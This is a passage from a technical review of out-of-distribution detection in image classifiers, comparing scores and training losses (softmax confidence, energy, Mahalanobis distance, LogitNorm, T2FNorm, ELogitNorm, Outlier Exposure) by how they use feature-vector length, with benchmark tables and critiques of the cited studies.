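No method in *OpenOOD v1.5* scored best on every benchmark. Rankings changed most for methods that modify activations before computing a score. One of these, ASH, removes most of the smaller activations. It had a far-OOD AUROC of 95.7% on ImageNet but 78.5% on CIFAR-10, where plain softmax confidence reached 90.7%.

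### Recent scores based on activation size

Newer methods continue to modify activations. Many networks average each channel over all positions in the image to produce one entry of h, so a channel with activations of 8, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions gives the same entry, 2, as a channel with an activation of 2 everywhere. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such channels by replacing the average with either the maximum (8 and 2 in this example) or the average plus γ times the standard deviation (3.7 and 2 with γ = 0.5).

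An existing detection score then uses the new vector in place of h. On ImageNet, Hassan and colleagues obtained these averages over five far-OOD collections, using the version with the standard deviation:

| AUROC / FPR95 | Softmax confidence | Energy score | Partner score alone | Partner score with DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.0% / 65.5% | 87.0% / 59.1% | 94.7% / 24.8% (SCALE) | 95.0% / 22.8% |
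| ConvNeXt-B | 74.3% / 78.1% | 87.3% / 50.3% | 86.8% / 67.2% (nearest neighbours) | 90.2% / 39.4% |
| Swin-B | 81.8% / 61.3% | 62.5% / 78.5% | 87.0% / 69.1% (nearest neighbours) | 91.6% / 37.2% |

On ResNet-50, most of the improvement over the energy score comes from SCALE, an earlier method that modifies activations. Adding DAVIS to SCALE lowers FPR95 by only two points, which the paper reports as a relative reduction of about 8%. The gains on ConvNeXt-B and Swin-B are much larger, but on those networks DAVIS is combined with a score based on distance to the nearest training features, which doesn't treat larger activations as more familiar. DAVIS shows that averaging discards useful information, but these results aren't evidence that magnitude is a good score.

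The improvement on ResNet-50 nearly disappears for near-OOD images. On SSB-hard and NINCO, two collections of new classes, SCALE had AUROCs of 77.4% and 85.4% alone, and 77.4% and 85.6% with DAVIS. Softmax confidence and the energy score were practically tied on both collections.

The energy score's failure on Swin-B, a transformer, is further evidence against a fixed ranking of detection scores. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* likewise found in 2025 that a different score did best on each of three architectures: softmax confidence on ResNet-50d, the energy score on MobileNetV3 and the maximum logit on a Swin Transformer.

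Garg and Wang (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Angular-Magnitude Likelihood and Targeted Feature Refinement*, combine the two signals explicitly. Their score is

S = α log MSP + (1 − α) log N

where N is an L2 norm from a block chosen by Yu and colleagues' method, and the softmax uses a temperature of 5. They add attention modules to a ResNet-18 and train it on CIFAR-10, so its results aren't comparable with those of an ordinary network. On this network, however, they measured both the norm alone and the combined score. Adding softmax confidence raised the far-OOD AUROC from 96.5% to 98.0% and lowered the FPR95 from 17.6% to 10.6%. With CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data, the AUROC rose from 91.3% to 92.5%.

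This is good evidence that softmax confidence contains information that the block's norm lacks. It doesn't show that the norm contains information that softmax confidence lacks, because Garg and Wang give no result for softmax confidence alone on the modified network. The reported gain may also be somewhat too high, since it uses the α and temperature that did best in their sensitivity tests.

### One architecture, different results

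Comparing detection scores on the same network is fair, but the result may apply only to that network. Three of the studies above tested a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, using images of house numbers as the out-of-distribution data. Park and colleagues found that softmax confidence had a higher AUROC than the energy score (96.9% versus 93.9%). Yu and colleagues found the opposite (92.2% versus 94.1%), as did Wang and colleagues (93.7% versus 94.6%).

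The disagreement is much larger for GradNorm, a score that depends heavily on L1 length. It measures the gradient of the divergence between the network's probabilities and equal probabilities for all classes. For the weights of the final layer, the L1 norm of this gradient works out as

GradNorm = ‖h‖₁ · Σ_k |p_k − 1/K|

The GradNorm score is thus the product of feature magnitude (L1 norm) and a measure of confidence. With ten classes, the confidence measure is close to 1.8 for every confident prediction, so differences in the score come mostly from feature magnitude. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, *OpenOOD v1.5* reports a far-OOD AUROC of 57.6% for GradNorm, while Hassan and colleagues report 93.5%.

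Random variation between training runs is unlikely to explain this, because the standard deviation over OpenOOD's three runs was only about three points. The two studies used partly different OOD collections, but OpenOOD's near-OOD result was also close to chance, at 54.9%. The most likely causes are differences in how the two groups trained their networks or implemented the score. Park and colleagues' 92.4% for L1 length may therefore not be typical of ResNet-18.

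On ImageNet, Hassan and colleagues' ResNet-50 results for softmax confidence and the energy score on near-OOD images match OpenOOD's almost to the second decimal place. The two papers probably used the same pretrained network, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

The newer scores are harder to compare with softmax confidence because they have settings chosen for each benchmark, while softmax confidence has none to tune. Hassan and colleagues set γ to 3.0 for CIFAR networks, 0.5 for older ImageNet architectures and 2.0 for newer ones. They chose these values using noisy training-type images instead of real OOD data, which avoids tuning γ on the test collections. But they also report the best-performing partner score in each case, which can make the method look better than it would in an application where the best partner isn't known in advance.

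These comparisons measure detection but not calibration. Yu and colleagues' modified softmax confidence is still a probability, so they could have computed its ECE. Replacing the length of h improved the confidence's AUROC but could have made the probabilities more or less accurate on familiar images.

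## Measurements of feature magnitude across many pretrained models

Much of the evidence that unfamiliar images have shorter feature vectors comes from fairly small networks trained on small images. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein tested detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers that anyone can download, including convolutional networks and transformers of many sizes. Some of these had trained only on ImageNet, others first on much larger collections. (Feature magnitude means L2 length in this section unless stated otherwise.)

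Müller and Hein compared the lengths of feature vectors across a range of pretrained models. Photographs from NINCO, a dataset of classes outside ImageNet that was checked to remove ImageNet objects, often had longer feature vectors than ImageNet photographs, whether or not the model had been pretrained on a larger dataset. Noise images tended to have shorter vectors. In a network with this pattern, a detector that treats longer vectors as more familiar can reject noise and still accept an object of an unknown class. Müller and Hein point out that Park and colleagues, who reported shorter vectors for unfamiliar inputs, mostly studied simple networks trained for a very long time.

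For one model, the transformer SwinV2-B, they report instead that a large fraction of the NINCO images had fairly short vectors. These observations are compatible because a tendency across several models can have exceptions, and a group of vectors can be longer on average and still include many short ones. But unfamiliar inputs don't always produce smaller features. Whether they do depends on the network and the kind of image.

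### How the Mahalanobis distance works

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a feature vector lies from the average of a class, relative to how much features usually vary in that direction. To use it as a detector, one takes four steps:

1. Average the training feature vectors of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
2. Subtract from each training vector the mean of its class, and compute a single covariance matrix Σ from all the differences. It records how widely the features spread in each direction.
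3. For a new feature vector h, compute (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) for every class.
4. Take the smallest of these distances, with a minus sign so that a higher score means more familiar.

For example, suppose a class has mean (10, 0), with variance 4 along the first axis, variance 1 along the second, and no correlation. The vectors (14, 0) and (10, 4) are both four units from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 16/4 = 4 and 16/1 = 16. The second vector is more unusual because the class's features vary less along the second axis.

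The method models each class c as a Gaussian with its own mean μ_c and a shared covariance Σ. In high dimensions, vectors drawn from one class have nearly the same length, because their squared length stays close to the trace of Σ plus ‖μ_c‖². For example, a vector with 1,024 independent standard normal entries has an average length of about 32, with a standard deviation of about 0.7.

SwinV2-B's feature vectors also have 1,024 dimensions, but their lengths vary far more than the Gaussian model predicts, both between and within classes, so a single covariance matrix fits the classes poorly. In the vision transformer ViT-B/16, trained with a carefully chosen mix of image augmentation and regularisation ("augreg"), the lengths behaved roughly as the Gaussian model predicts. SwinV2-B was the more accurate classifier, at 87.1% against 84.5%, but it was much worse at detecting NINCO images with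 the Mahalanobis distance. Its FPR95 was 58.2%, compared with 31.3% for the ViT.

Müller and Hein then changed only the length of the SwinV2-B's NINCO vectors. Doubling it eliminated the false acceptances. At about half the original length, the detector accepted every NINCO image as in-distribution, and it still did when they shrank the vectors to zero, even though a vector of length zero contains no evidence for any class.

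### How one signal can have two signs

Logit-based scores and distance-based scores treat a long feature vector in opposite ways. Take a class whose weight vector has length 1 and whose mean points in the same direction with length 10. Let the variance in that direction be 25, and compare three vectors that also point that way:

| Feature magnitude | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
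| 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 |

The vector of length 20 is the most familiar of the three by maximum logit and the least familiar by distance. The logit measures the amount of evidence for the class, so more evidence always gives a better score. The distance depends on how typical that amount is, so it can penalise too much evidence as well as too little.

In principle, the distance should therefore also flag short vectors, but it often doesn't, because the detector uses the distance to the nearest class and classes differ in average length. If another class had a mean of length 4 in nearly the same direction, the vector of length 5 would lie very close to it. Müller and Hein attribute the strong link between length and distance in SwinV2-B to these differences between classes.

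A length score and the Mahalanobis distance can therefore fail on different inputs. A plain black image may produce a short feature vector, which the length score rejects but the Mahalanobis distance accepts. If a photograph of an unknown class produces a long vector, the length score accepts it, though the Mahalanobis distance may reject it.

Cook, Lavoie and Waslander (2024) encountered the same conflict with a different method in *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows*. A normalising flow is a network that learns a reversible mapping from feature vectors to a normal distribution, which gives a probability density for each vector. Very long vectors are rare, so the flow may assign them a low density. A perfect picture of a cat could then count as unfamiliar because the classifier responds to it unusually strongly.

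They avoided this by scaling every feature vector to length 1 before training the flow, which substantially improved detection of far-OOD images. With a ResNet-50, their flow separated ImageNet from texture images with an AUROC of 98.2%, compared with 80.5% for softmax confidence. It did worse than softmax confidence on photographs of places (72.5% compared with 80.5%).

The rescaled flow is not given the original length, but it still tended to assign a higher density to images with longer original vectors, and the classifier was more often right about those images. In this network, longer vectors therefore also tend to point in typical directions. Cook and colleagues found no such relation when they trained the flow on vectors of the original length.

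### Distances that point the wrong way in language models

A distance score can also rank inputs backwards for reasons unrelated to feature length. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, tested this on language models, mainly the small Qwen3-0.6B. He summarised each text with nine numbers describing how the model's internal representation changes from layer to layer, then measured a Mahalanobis-type distance from a reference set of normal texts. The nine numbers don't include feature magnitude. An "unfamiliar" text here is one unlike the reference texts, such as a toxic one, rather than one absent from the model's training data.

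Differences in text length can inflate a score's AUROC. One published score, adapted to input texts, separated spam from normal messages with an AUROC of 91.9%, but this dropped to 53.0% when the comparison included only messages of similar length.

With length matched, the distance score tended to rank hate speech as more normal than the reference type of text (AUROC 44.4%). The nine features were still informative, since a linear classifier trained on them with labelled examples reached 64.4%.

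The reversal came from the groups' different spreads. A group's average squared distance from the reference is the squared distance of its centre plus its spread around that centre. Suppose the reference point is 0, normal texts lie at −5 and 5, and hateful texts lie at 2 and 4. The centre of the hateful texts is farther from the reference (3 instead of 0), but their average squared distance is 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 0 + 25 = 25 for the normal texts.

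To test this explanation, Saghir moved the unfamiliar points towards or away from their own centre until both groups had the same spread. The AUROC for hate speech rose to 54.5%. For spam, where the distance had worked, it fell from 74.2% to 63.6%, because the wide spread of the spam messages had made them easier to detect.

The effect is real but not general. It recurred on a separate collection of toxic comments (46.7%) and on ironic tweets (43.5%). Of ten other evaluations, five were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. Flipping the sign would correct the tasks where the ranking is backwards, but this requires labelled examples of the unfamiliar class, which a detector usually doesn't have.

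### Discarding the length

Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the class means, the covariance matrix and the distances. The resulting score depends only on direction. These are FPR95 values on NINCO:

| Model | Softmax confidence | Mahalanobis, original length | Mahalanobis, length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 48.2% | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| ConvNeXtV2-L | 38.7% | 34.6% | 18.4% |
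| ViT-B/16, augreg | 56.8% | 31.3% | 35.7% |
| Average of all 44 models | 58.9% | 53.8% | 42.9% |

The SwinV2-B and ConvNeXtV2-L versions in this table were also trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Discarding the length of the feature vectors improved OOD detection with the Mahalanobis distance in 41 of the 44 models, averaged over five OOD datasets. Two of the three exceptions were augreg ViTs, whose feature lengths already varied little.

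Removing length also fixed the SwinV2-B detector's failures on simple synthetic images. The detector had accepted at least 10% of the images in ten of the 17 sets, but it did so in none of them after length was removed.

This is strong evidence that the Mahalanobis distance misuses length, but weaker evidence that length is uninformative, because a score that used length with the right sign for each network might have done even better. Removing length isn't enough on its own to beat softmax confidence, since a nearest-neighbour score that also uses vectors of length 1 had a slightly worse average FPR95, at 61.5%.

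*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* includes a test of partial removal. The exponent α of its method, FOLD, sets how much of the length to remove. The same treatment applied to two standard scores gave these results, as AUROC and FPR95:

| Length | CIFAR-10, softmax confidence | ImageNet-200, softmax confidence | ImageNet-200, energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept (α = 0) | 89.8% / 37.2% | 87.4% / 43.2% | 87.5% / 45.0% |
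| Partly removed | 91.9% / 28.2% | 88.3% / 40.6% | 87.4% / 44.8% |
| Removed (α = 1) | 92.0% / 27.8% | 87.7% / 40.4% | 64.9% / 88.0% |

Removing feature length considerably improves softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it severely degrades the energy score and lowers FOLD's own AUROC from 87.8% to 62.2%. The paper concludes that full normalisation discards informative magnitude cues on more complex datasets.

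I doubt this explanation, because softmax confidence loses the same cues on ImageNet-200 and still gets slightly better. Temperature is a more likely cause. Shrinking every vector to length 1 makes all logits small, as a very high temperature would. For small logits, the energy score is approximately

log Σ_k exp(l_k) ≈ log K + (average logit)

so it hardly depends on which class leads. If the weight vectors average to zero, it's almost the same for every input. Softmax confidence still ranks inputs by the average lead of the largest logit, which is why it survives. FOLD's curvature score depends on the probabilities, and these become nearly equal for all inputs.

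A fairer test would give every feature vector the average length instead, as Tian and colleagues did in their experiment. The softmax column comes closest to such a test. In that column, keeping part of the length adds only 0.7 points of AUROC over removing it all, and FPR95 gets slightly worse. Full normalisation may do little harm on CIFAR-10 because its network has fewer classes or produces larger logits from a vector of length 1.

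The right amount of normalisation is also hard to choose without examples of unfamiliar data. A variant called AutoFOLD creates substitutes for this data by deleting the correct class's logit from familiar images, then picks the α that best separates the altered logits from the originals. AutoFOLD matched the hand-set α on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.5%, but lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 81.9% to 79.8%.

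### Layer normalisation in transformers

Many transformers contain a step that removes most of the length before the classification layer. Layer normalisation takes a vector z with d entries, subtracts their average m, divides by their standard deviation s, and then applies a learned gain γ_i and offset β_i to each entry:

h_i = γ_i · (z_i − m) / s + β_i

Before the gains and offsets are applied, the result has length √d. (Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero, which matters only when the entries are nearly equal.) If every gain were 1 and every offset 0, all feature vectors would have the same length.

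For example, z = (3, 1, −1, −3) becomes (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34), which has length 2. Doubling every entry of z gives the same result. With gains of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the length rises to 3.07. But z = (1, 3, −3, −1), which has the same original length, has length 2.14 after those gains because its first entry is smaller.

When h comes directly from this step, its length depends on the relative sizes of the entries of z, not on their overall scale. This undermines the simplest version of the filtering explanation for such networks. Halving every activation leaves h unchanged, so an unfamiliar image can have a shorter feature vector only if its activations form a different pattern.

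Some networks normalise h at each image position and then average over positions. The average keeps the vectors' full length only if they all point in the same direction; otherwise they partly cancel. A short feature vector may therefore mean that different parts of the image activate different features, which could happen with a familiar object in a cluttered scene.

Feature lengths can still vary strongly even with layer normalisation. Müller and Hein compared four ViTs with identical architectures, and the lengths varied strongly in all but the augreg model.

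### The effects of pretraining and architecture

Across the 44 models, softmax confidence and the energy score are practically tied on NINCO, with average FPR95 values of 58.9% and 58.6%. This average hides a split. The energy score is better in 22 of the 23 models that had also trained on labels from a larger version of ImageNet with thousands of additional classes. In the remaining 21 models, it is better in only four. Five architectures have a base-size version in both groups:

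| FPR95 on NINCO | Standard ImageNet only: softmax | Energy | With the larger version: softmax | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 64.1% | 89.4% | 46.2% | 43.0% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 62.9% | 73.9% | 41.4% | 30.1% |
| DeiT3-B | 66.7% | 87.8% | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| SwinV2-B | 69.5% | 72.6% | 48.2% | 38.3% |
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 72.2% | 71.7% | 56.8% | 45.2% |

In all five, both scores do better with the extra training data, and in four their order reverses. In the fifth, the ViT, the energy score was already ahead, and its lead grows from 0.5 to 11.6 points. The energy score includes the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards, so this level seems to be a useful sign of familiarity mainly after broad pretraining. One possible reason is that the larger version of ImageNet includes some of NINCO's classes, in which case these images weren't new to the network. The comparison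 also doesn't isolate feature magnitude, because the energy score depends on angles and biases too.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, ranked a large set of scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network they trained from scratch, and on a pretrained ViT they fine-tuned. They used four training datasets with 10 to 200 classes, sorted the OOD collections into near, middle and far, and applied statistical tests to find which scores were indistinguishable from the best.

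Softmax confidence and other probability-based scores were among the best on both networks for detecting misclassified familiar images. For unfamiliar images, the best scores depended on the network. On VGG-13, the energy score and the maximum logit were often among the best for near-OOD images, but scores based on angles, neighbours and distances to class boundaries replaced them as the images became less familiar. On the ViT, GradNorm was among the most consistent scores at all three levels of unfamiliarity.

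GradNorm multiplies the L1 feature magnitude by a measure of confidence, so its success on the ViT suggests that familiar images can have larger L1 magnitudes in that model. This evidence is indirect because the confidence factor may account for much of the success. GradNorm also did especially well on features that had first been projected onto directions typical of the predicted class, which removes part of their magnitude.

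Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier explain the difference by how tightly each network packs its classes. In the VGG-13 trained on 200 classes, features gathered closely around evenly spaced class means that lined up with the weight vectors, so the angle to a class mean was a good test of whether an input was familiar. The ViT's classes were looser and less well aligned. But the networks differ in architecture and pretraining, so either could be responsible. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also acknowledge that they did not fully check whether the ViT's pretraining data overlapped with the OOD classes.

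One comparison in Müller and Hein's collection is much closer to a controlled experiment. Two of the ViT-B/16 models started from the same pretrained checkpoint and differed only in their fine-tuning on ImageNet. With the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, the augreg model, whose feature lengths were nearly constant, had an FPR95 of 31.3%. The other model, whose feature lengths varied widely, had an FPR95 of 69.8%, although it was slightly more accurate (85.1% against 84.5%). Removing the length lowered its FPR95 to 45.9%.

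Neither the architecture nor the pretraining can explain this gap, so fine-tuning alone can change how feature magnitude behaves. But the two fine-tuning recipes differed in both learning rate and image augmentation, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Most other pairs among the 44 models differ in more ways, such as size, image resolution, training data and loss. Several also share a training recipe, so they aren't independent tests. Finding out what makes feature magnitude a good or bad signal requires changing one part of the training while holding the rest fixed.

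## Experiments that change feature magnitude during training

Training experiments come closer to showing cause and effect than comparisons of downloaded networks do. Researchers keep the architecture and images the same, change the loss so that feature vectors get longer or shorter, and measure out-of-distribution detection and calibration. These experiments still don't isolate the effect of magnitude, because a new loss also changes the class weights and the directions of the feature vectors.

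Removing feature length from a detection score without changing the network tests whether that network's lengths contain useful information. If one instead trains a new network and keeps the old score, detection may improve because of the lengths, the directions or both. Also scoring the new network without length helps to separate these explanations.

### A loss that does not depend on length

Wei and colleagues introduced LogitNorm in 2022 to reduce overconfidence. It divides the logits by their own L2 length before computing the usual loss. If l is the list of all logits and y the correct class,

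loss = −log [ exp(l_y / (τ‖l‖)) / Σ_k exp(l_k / (τ‖l‖)) ]

where τ is a fixed temperature. Under ordinary cross-entropy, doubling the logits of a correctly classified image lowers the loss. Under LogitNorm, doubling them changes nothing. Without biases, doubling the feature vector doubles the logits, so the loss doesn't depend on feature magnitude either.

The gradient shows the same thing. Let q be the probabilities inside the loss, e_y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and u = l/‖l‖. The gradient with respect to the logits is

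(1 / (τ‖l‖)) · [ (q − e_y) − (u · (q − e_y)) u ]

The first term in the brackets has the form of the ordinary cross-entropy gradient, and the second subtracts the first term's component along l. The result is perpendicular to l, so it pushes l toward a better direction without pushing it to grow longer.

The temperature τ matters because the normalised logits have length 1. With ten classes and τ = 1, the correct class could get a probability of at most 24%, so the loss could never get close to zero. At τ = 0.04, a common setting, the maximum is practically 100%.

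One might expect such training to make length meaningless. Regmi, Panthi and colleagues (2023), in *T2FNorm*, found the opposite. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with three methods and measured L2 feature magnitude afterwards, without normalisation:

| Training method | Length, familiar images | Length, unfamiliar images | FPR95, softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 6.16 | 5.43 | 53.4% |
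| LogitNorm | 1.90 | 0.69 | 22.1% |
| T2FNorm | 0.90 | 0.15 | 19.7% |

After ordinary training, the feature vectors of in-distribution images were on average only 13% longer than those of out-of-distribution images. They were nearly three times as long after training with LogitNorm, and six times as long with T2FNorm, the method Regmi and colleagues proposed. Both methods made softmax confidence much better at detecting out-of-distribution images.

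Shortening the logits can also leave a network badly calibrated even when it detects unfamiliar images well. After training with LogitNorm, the logits had an average L2 length of 1.98 for familiar images and 0.80 for unfamiliar ones. With ten classes, logits of those lengths limit softmax confidence to at most 47% and 21%, respectively. The gap helps detection, but a confidence below 47% is far too low for a network that classifies 94% of familiar images correctly.

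### Removing length only when scoring

T2FNorm normalises the feature vector instead of the logits:

1. During training, replace h with h / (τ‖h‖). With τ = 0.1, every feature vector then has length 10.
2. To predict a class for a new image, do the same.
3. To compute a detection score, divide h by τ but not by its length.

In the third step, feature vectors have an average length of 9 for familiar images and 1.5 for unfamiliar ones. Familiar images therefore get logits about as large as those the final layer received in training, while unfamiliar images get much smaller ones.

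Regmi and colleagues then normalised the feature vectors during scoring as well as training. The FPR95 on CIFAR-10 rose from 19.7% to 48.66%, close to the ordinary network's 53.4%. The weights and the direction of every feature vector were the same in both tests, so the vectors' length must explain the difference. Normalising during scoring eliminated about 86% of T2FNorm's improvement over ordinary training.

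This is a fairer test than shrinking every vector to length 1. If the normalisation at scoring uses the same τ, every vector gets length 10, close to the average of 9 for familiar images, so the loss of detection can't come from a change in the overall scale of the logits.

The result shows that feature magnitude can carry most of the information a detector uses, and that softmax confidence can use that information. This may not hold in every network. In the experiments with the curvature score FOLD, removing magnitude from the features of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network made softmax confidence a better detector. That test also changed the temperature, but the contrast suggests that the training method determines how informative magnitude is.

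Regmi and colleagues argue that training places familiar images on a sphere, while unfamiliar images fall inside it because they don't activate the learned features. Their explanation for unfamiliar images agrees with the filtering account, but their explanation for familiar ones is incomplete. The loss is the same whatever the length of a training image's feature vector, so it doesn't explain why that length settles near 0.9.

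A possible reason comes from Draganov and colleagues' account of self-supervised training, in which training steps lengthen the feature vectors and weight decay shrinks them. The vectors for images that resemble the training data could grow more, while those for unfamiliar images could mostly shrink. Training T2FNorm networks with different amounts of weight decay would test this.

T2FNorm also worked with more detection scores than LogitNorm did. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, the energy score had an AUROC of 81.0% after ordinary training, 73.5% after LogitNorm and 83.1% after T2FNorm. Regmi and colleagues connect this to the final layer, where LogitNorm left the weights small and similar to each other. The weights under T2FNorm varied about ten times as much, so each class depended more clearly on particular features. Accuracy changed little. On CIFAR-10, it was 94.8% for cross-entropy, 94.1%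 for LogitNorm and 94.9% for T2FNorm. All of these tests used small images, and Regmi and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to larger ones.

### Measuring distance from class boundaries

Ding, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, attribute LogitNorm's problems with some scores to what they call feature collapse, which takes two forms. In dimensional collapse, the features vary almost entirely along a few directions. In origin collapse, the features of unfamiliar images gather near the zero vector. Ding and colleagues observed origin collapse even after ordinary training, in a network with two-dimensional feature vectors, and argue that LogitNorm encourages it.

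Only dimensional collapse is plainly a defect, because it discards information that a score based on directions or distances might need. Origin collapse makes feature magnitude useful for detection, provided that familiar images don't collapse too.

Their argument relies on the logit length ‖l‖ being roughly proportional to the feature length ‖h‖, so that dividing by one amounts to dividing by the other. They state a lower bound on ‖l‖ that grows with ‖h‖, but it fails when the feature vector has more entries than there are classes, because much of its length can then lie in directions that don't affect the logits. They did find that the two lengths were approximately proportional in the networks they tested.

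Their replacement, ELogitNorm, divides the logits by the feature vector's average distance from the boundaries between the predicted class c and each other class:

D(h) = (1 / (K − 1)) Σ_{k≠c} (l_c − l_k) / ‖w_c − w_k‖

In the three-class network at 120 degrees, the feature vector of length 3 aligned with class 1 has logits (3, −1.5, −1.5), and the one of the same length on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 has logits (1.5, 1.5, −3). Both logit vectors have length 3.67, so LogitNorm divides them by the same number. For ELogitNorm, D is 2.60 for the aligned vector but 1.30 for the boundary vector, because the boundary vector is at distance zero from one of its two boundaries.

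If the classifier has no biases, the ELogitNorm loss still does not depend on feature magnitude, because doubling h doubles both the logits and D. It differs from the LogitNorm loss in how it depends on the direction of h. It also needs no temperature τ, because the network can raise its confidence by moving the class weights further apart.

Ding and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on the three smaller datasets and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the full ImageNet. These are the AUROCs of softmax confidence:

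| Training loss | CIFAR-10: near | Far | CIFAR-100: near | Far | ImageNet-200: near | Far | ImageNet: near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.0% | 90.7% | 80.3% | 77.8% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| LogitNorm | 92.3% | 96.7% | 78.5% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 93.0% | 74.6% | 91.5% |
| ELogitNorm | 92.9% | 96.7% | 79.7% | 84.5% | 83.1% | 93.6% | 76.9% | 93.2% |

Both losses improve far-OOD detection on every dataset. On ImageNet, the far-OOD FPR95 fell from 51.45% with cross-entropy to 31.32% with LogitNorm and 27.74% with ELogitNorm. Some of this improvement may come from extra training, because the cross-entropy results match those of the ready-made network in OpenOOD v1.5, whereas the ELogitNorm network was fine-tuned for 30 epochs.

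For near-OOD images, the only large improvement is on CIFAR-10. LogitNorm does worse than cross-entropy on the other three datasets, and ELogitNorm does worse on two of them. ELogitNorm improves slightly on ImageNet, where its AUROC rose from 80.0% to 83.2% on NINCO but fell from 72.1% to 70.5% on SSB-hard. The familiarity hypothesis predicts this difference between near-OOD and far-OOD results, since a loss that keeps familiar features strong will also keep the feature vectors of near-OOD images long.

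ELogitNorm doesn't improve every score either. On ImageNet-200, it lowered the near-OOD AUROC of SCALE, which modifies activations, from 84.8% to 80.8%. The supplement's statement that all tested scores improve on both near- and far-OOD data is therefore wrong.

### Calibration after length-free training

Ding and colleagues also claim better calibration, and they tested it directly. They computed the ECE on CIFAR-10 for each training loss, using the raw logits, the logits divided by τ‖l‖ and the logits divided by D:

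| Logits used for the probabilities | Trained with cross-entropy | Trained with LogitNorm | Trained with ELogitNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 3.3% | 58.7% | 26.7% |
| Divided by τ‖l‖ | 4.8% | 4.1% | 4.7% |
| Divided by D | 23.3% | 52.3% | 1.8% |

They conclude that ELogitNorm has the lowest ECE under every scaling, but in their table cross-entropy has the lowest ECE with raw logits and LogitNorm has the lowest with its own normalisation. ELogitNorm has the lowest value overall, 1.8%, when the logits are divided by D to compute the probabilities.

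LogitNorm's ECE of 58.7% reflects underconfidence, as expected from its short logits. With an accuracy of about 94%, this implies an average confidence of about 36%. Fitting one temperature on held-out images would probably remove much of the error, as it would for ELogitNorm's raw logits. A fair comparison would also apply temperature scaling to the network trained with cross-entropy. In 2017, Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a different CIFAR-10 network to 0.83%, so ELogitNorm's 1.8% is not evidence that it calibrates better than ordinary training followed by temperature scaling.

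The table also raises a problem for the claim of success on both tasks. Dividing by D gives good probabilities but removes feature magnitude from them. Post-hoc detection normally uses the raw logits, which keep the magnitude but give an ECE of 26.7%. If Ding and colleagues followed that practice, their calibration and detection results rely on different confidence scores from the same network.

They don't report how well the calibrated confidence detects unfamiliar images. The T2FNorm test suggests that it could do much worse, because normalising at scoring time undid most of the gain in that test. A practical system could compute both confidences, report one as the probability, and use the other to decide whether to accept the input. This would be a success for the training method, but it wouldn't show that one signal can serve both purposes.

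Ding and colleagues point out that T2FNorm has no comparable test of calibration. Regmi and colleagues show that T2FNorm lowers softmax confidence and describe this as reducing overconfidence, but lower confidence improves calibration only if it brings confidence closer to accuracy.

### Training with outlier images

Another way to change feature magnitude is to show the network outlier images during training, from classes outside the ones it has to learn, as examples of what it should not recognise. The test then uses further classes that are in neither group.

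Outlier Exposure trains the network to give every class the same probability on an outlier image. For K classes,

loss = average over familiar images of (−log p_y) + λ · average over outliers of (−(1/K) Σ_k log p_k)

with λ = 0.5 for images. The second term is smallest when all the logits are equal. In the 120-degree network, an outlier whose vector points along a class weight adds a term of 3.02 at length 3, 1.37 at length 1 and 1.10 at length 0, so training tends to shorten its vector.

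This pressure on length is indirect. Outlier Exposure would be equally satisfied by a long vector at right angles to all the class weights, which also has equal logits. The Objectosphere loss, which Dhamija and colleagues designed in 2018, closes this loophole. It uses nearly the same loss on the probabilities and adds a penalty on the L2 length itself:

- for an outlier, λ‖h‖²
- for a familiar image, λ · max(0, ξ − ‖h‖²)

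The first penalty shrinks the feature vectors of outliers towards length zero. The second lengthens those of familiar inputs until their squared length reaches ξ. If ξ = 10, for example, the second penalty stops acting at a length of 3.16.

A simpler method treats the outliers as one additional class and trains the network on all K + 1 classes with ordinary cross-entropy. The detector computes its score from the K real classes only. The network can give the outlier class a high probability only if the outliers' feature vectors are long enough. The method therefore uses the same images without rewarding small magnitudes, which makes it a good control.

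### When familiar features collapse too

Van den Bergh and colleagues compared these methods on small and large datasets. The small tests used four CIFAR-10 classes as the known classes and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as outliers. An equal number of other CIFAR-100 classes served as unknowns. The large tests, P1 to P3, divide up ImageNet classes. The outliers have little in common with the known classes in P1 but are similar to them in P2 and P3. All the networks started from random weights, so none had been pretrained on the unknown classes.

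These are the AUROCs for softmax confidence and the maximum logit in the test with 50 CIFAR-100 classes and in the two harder ImageNet tests:

| Training method | CIFAR: softmax | Maximum logit | P2: softmax | Maximum logit | P3: softmax | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, no outliers | 91.6% | 94.5% | 80.1% | 87.8% | 86.4% | 87.7% |
| Outlier Exposure | 98.2% | 98.3% | 84.5% | 85.1% | 87.5% | 87.2% |
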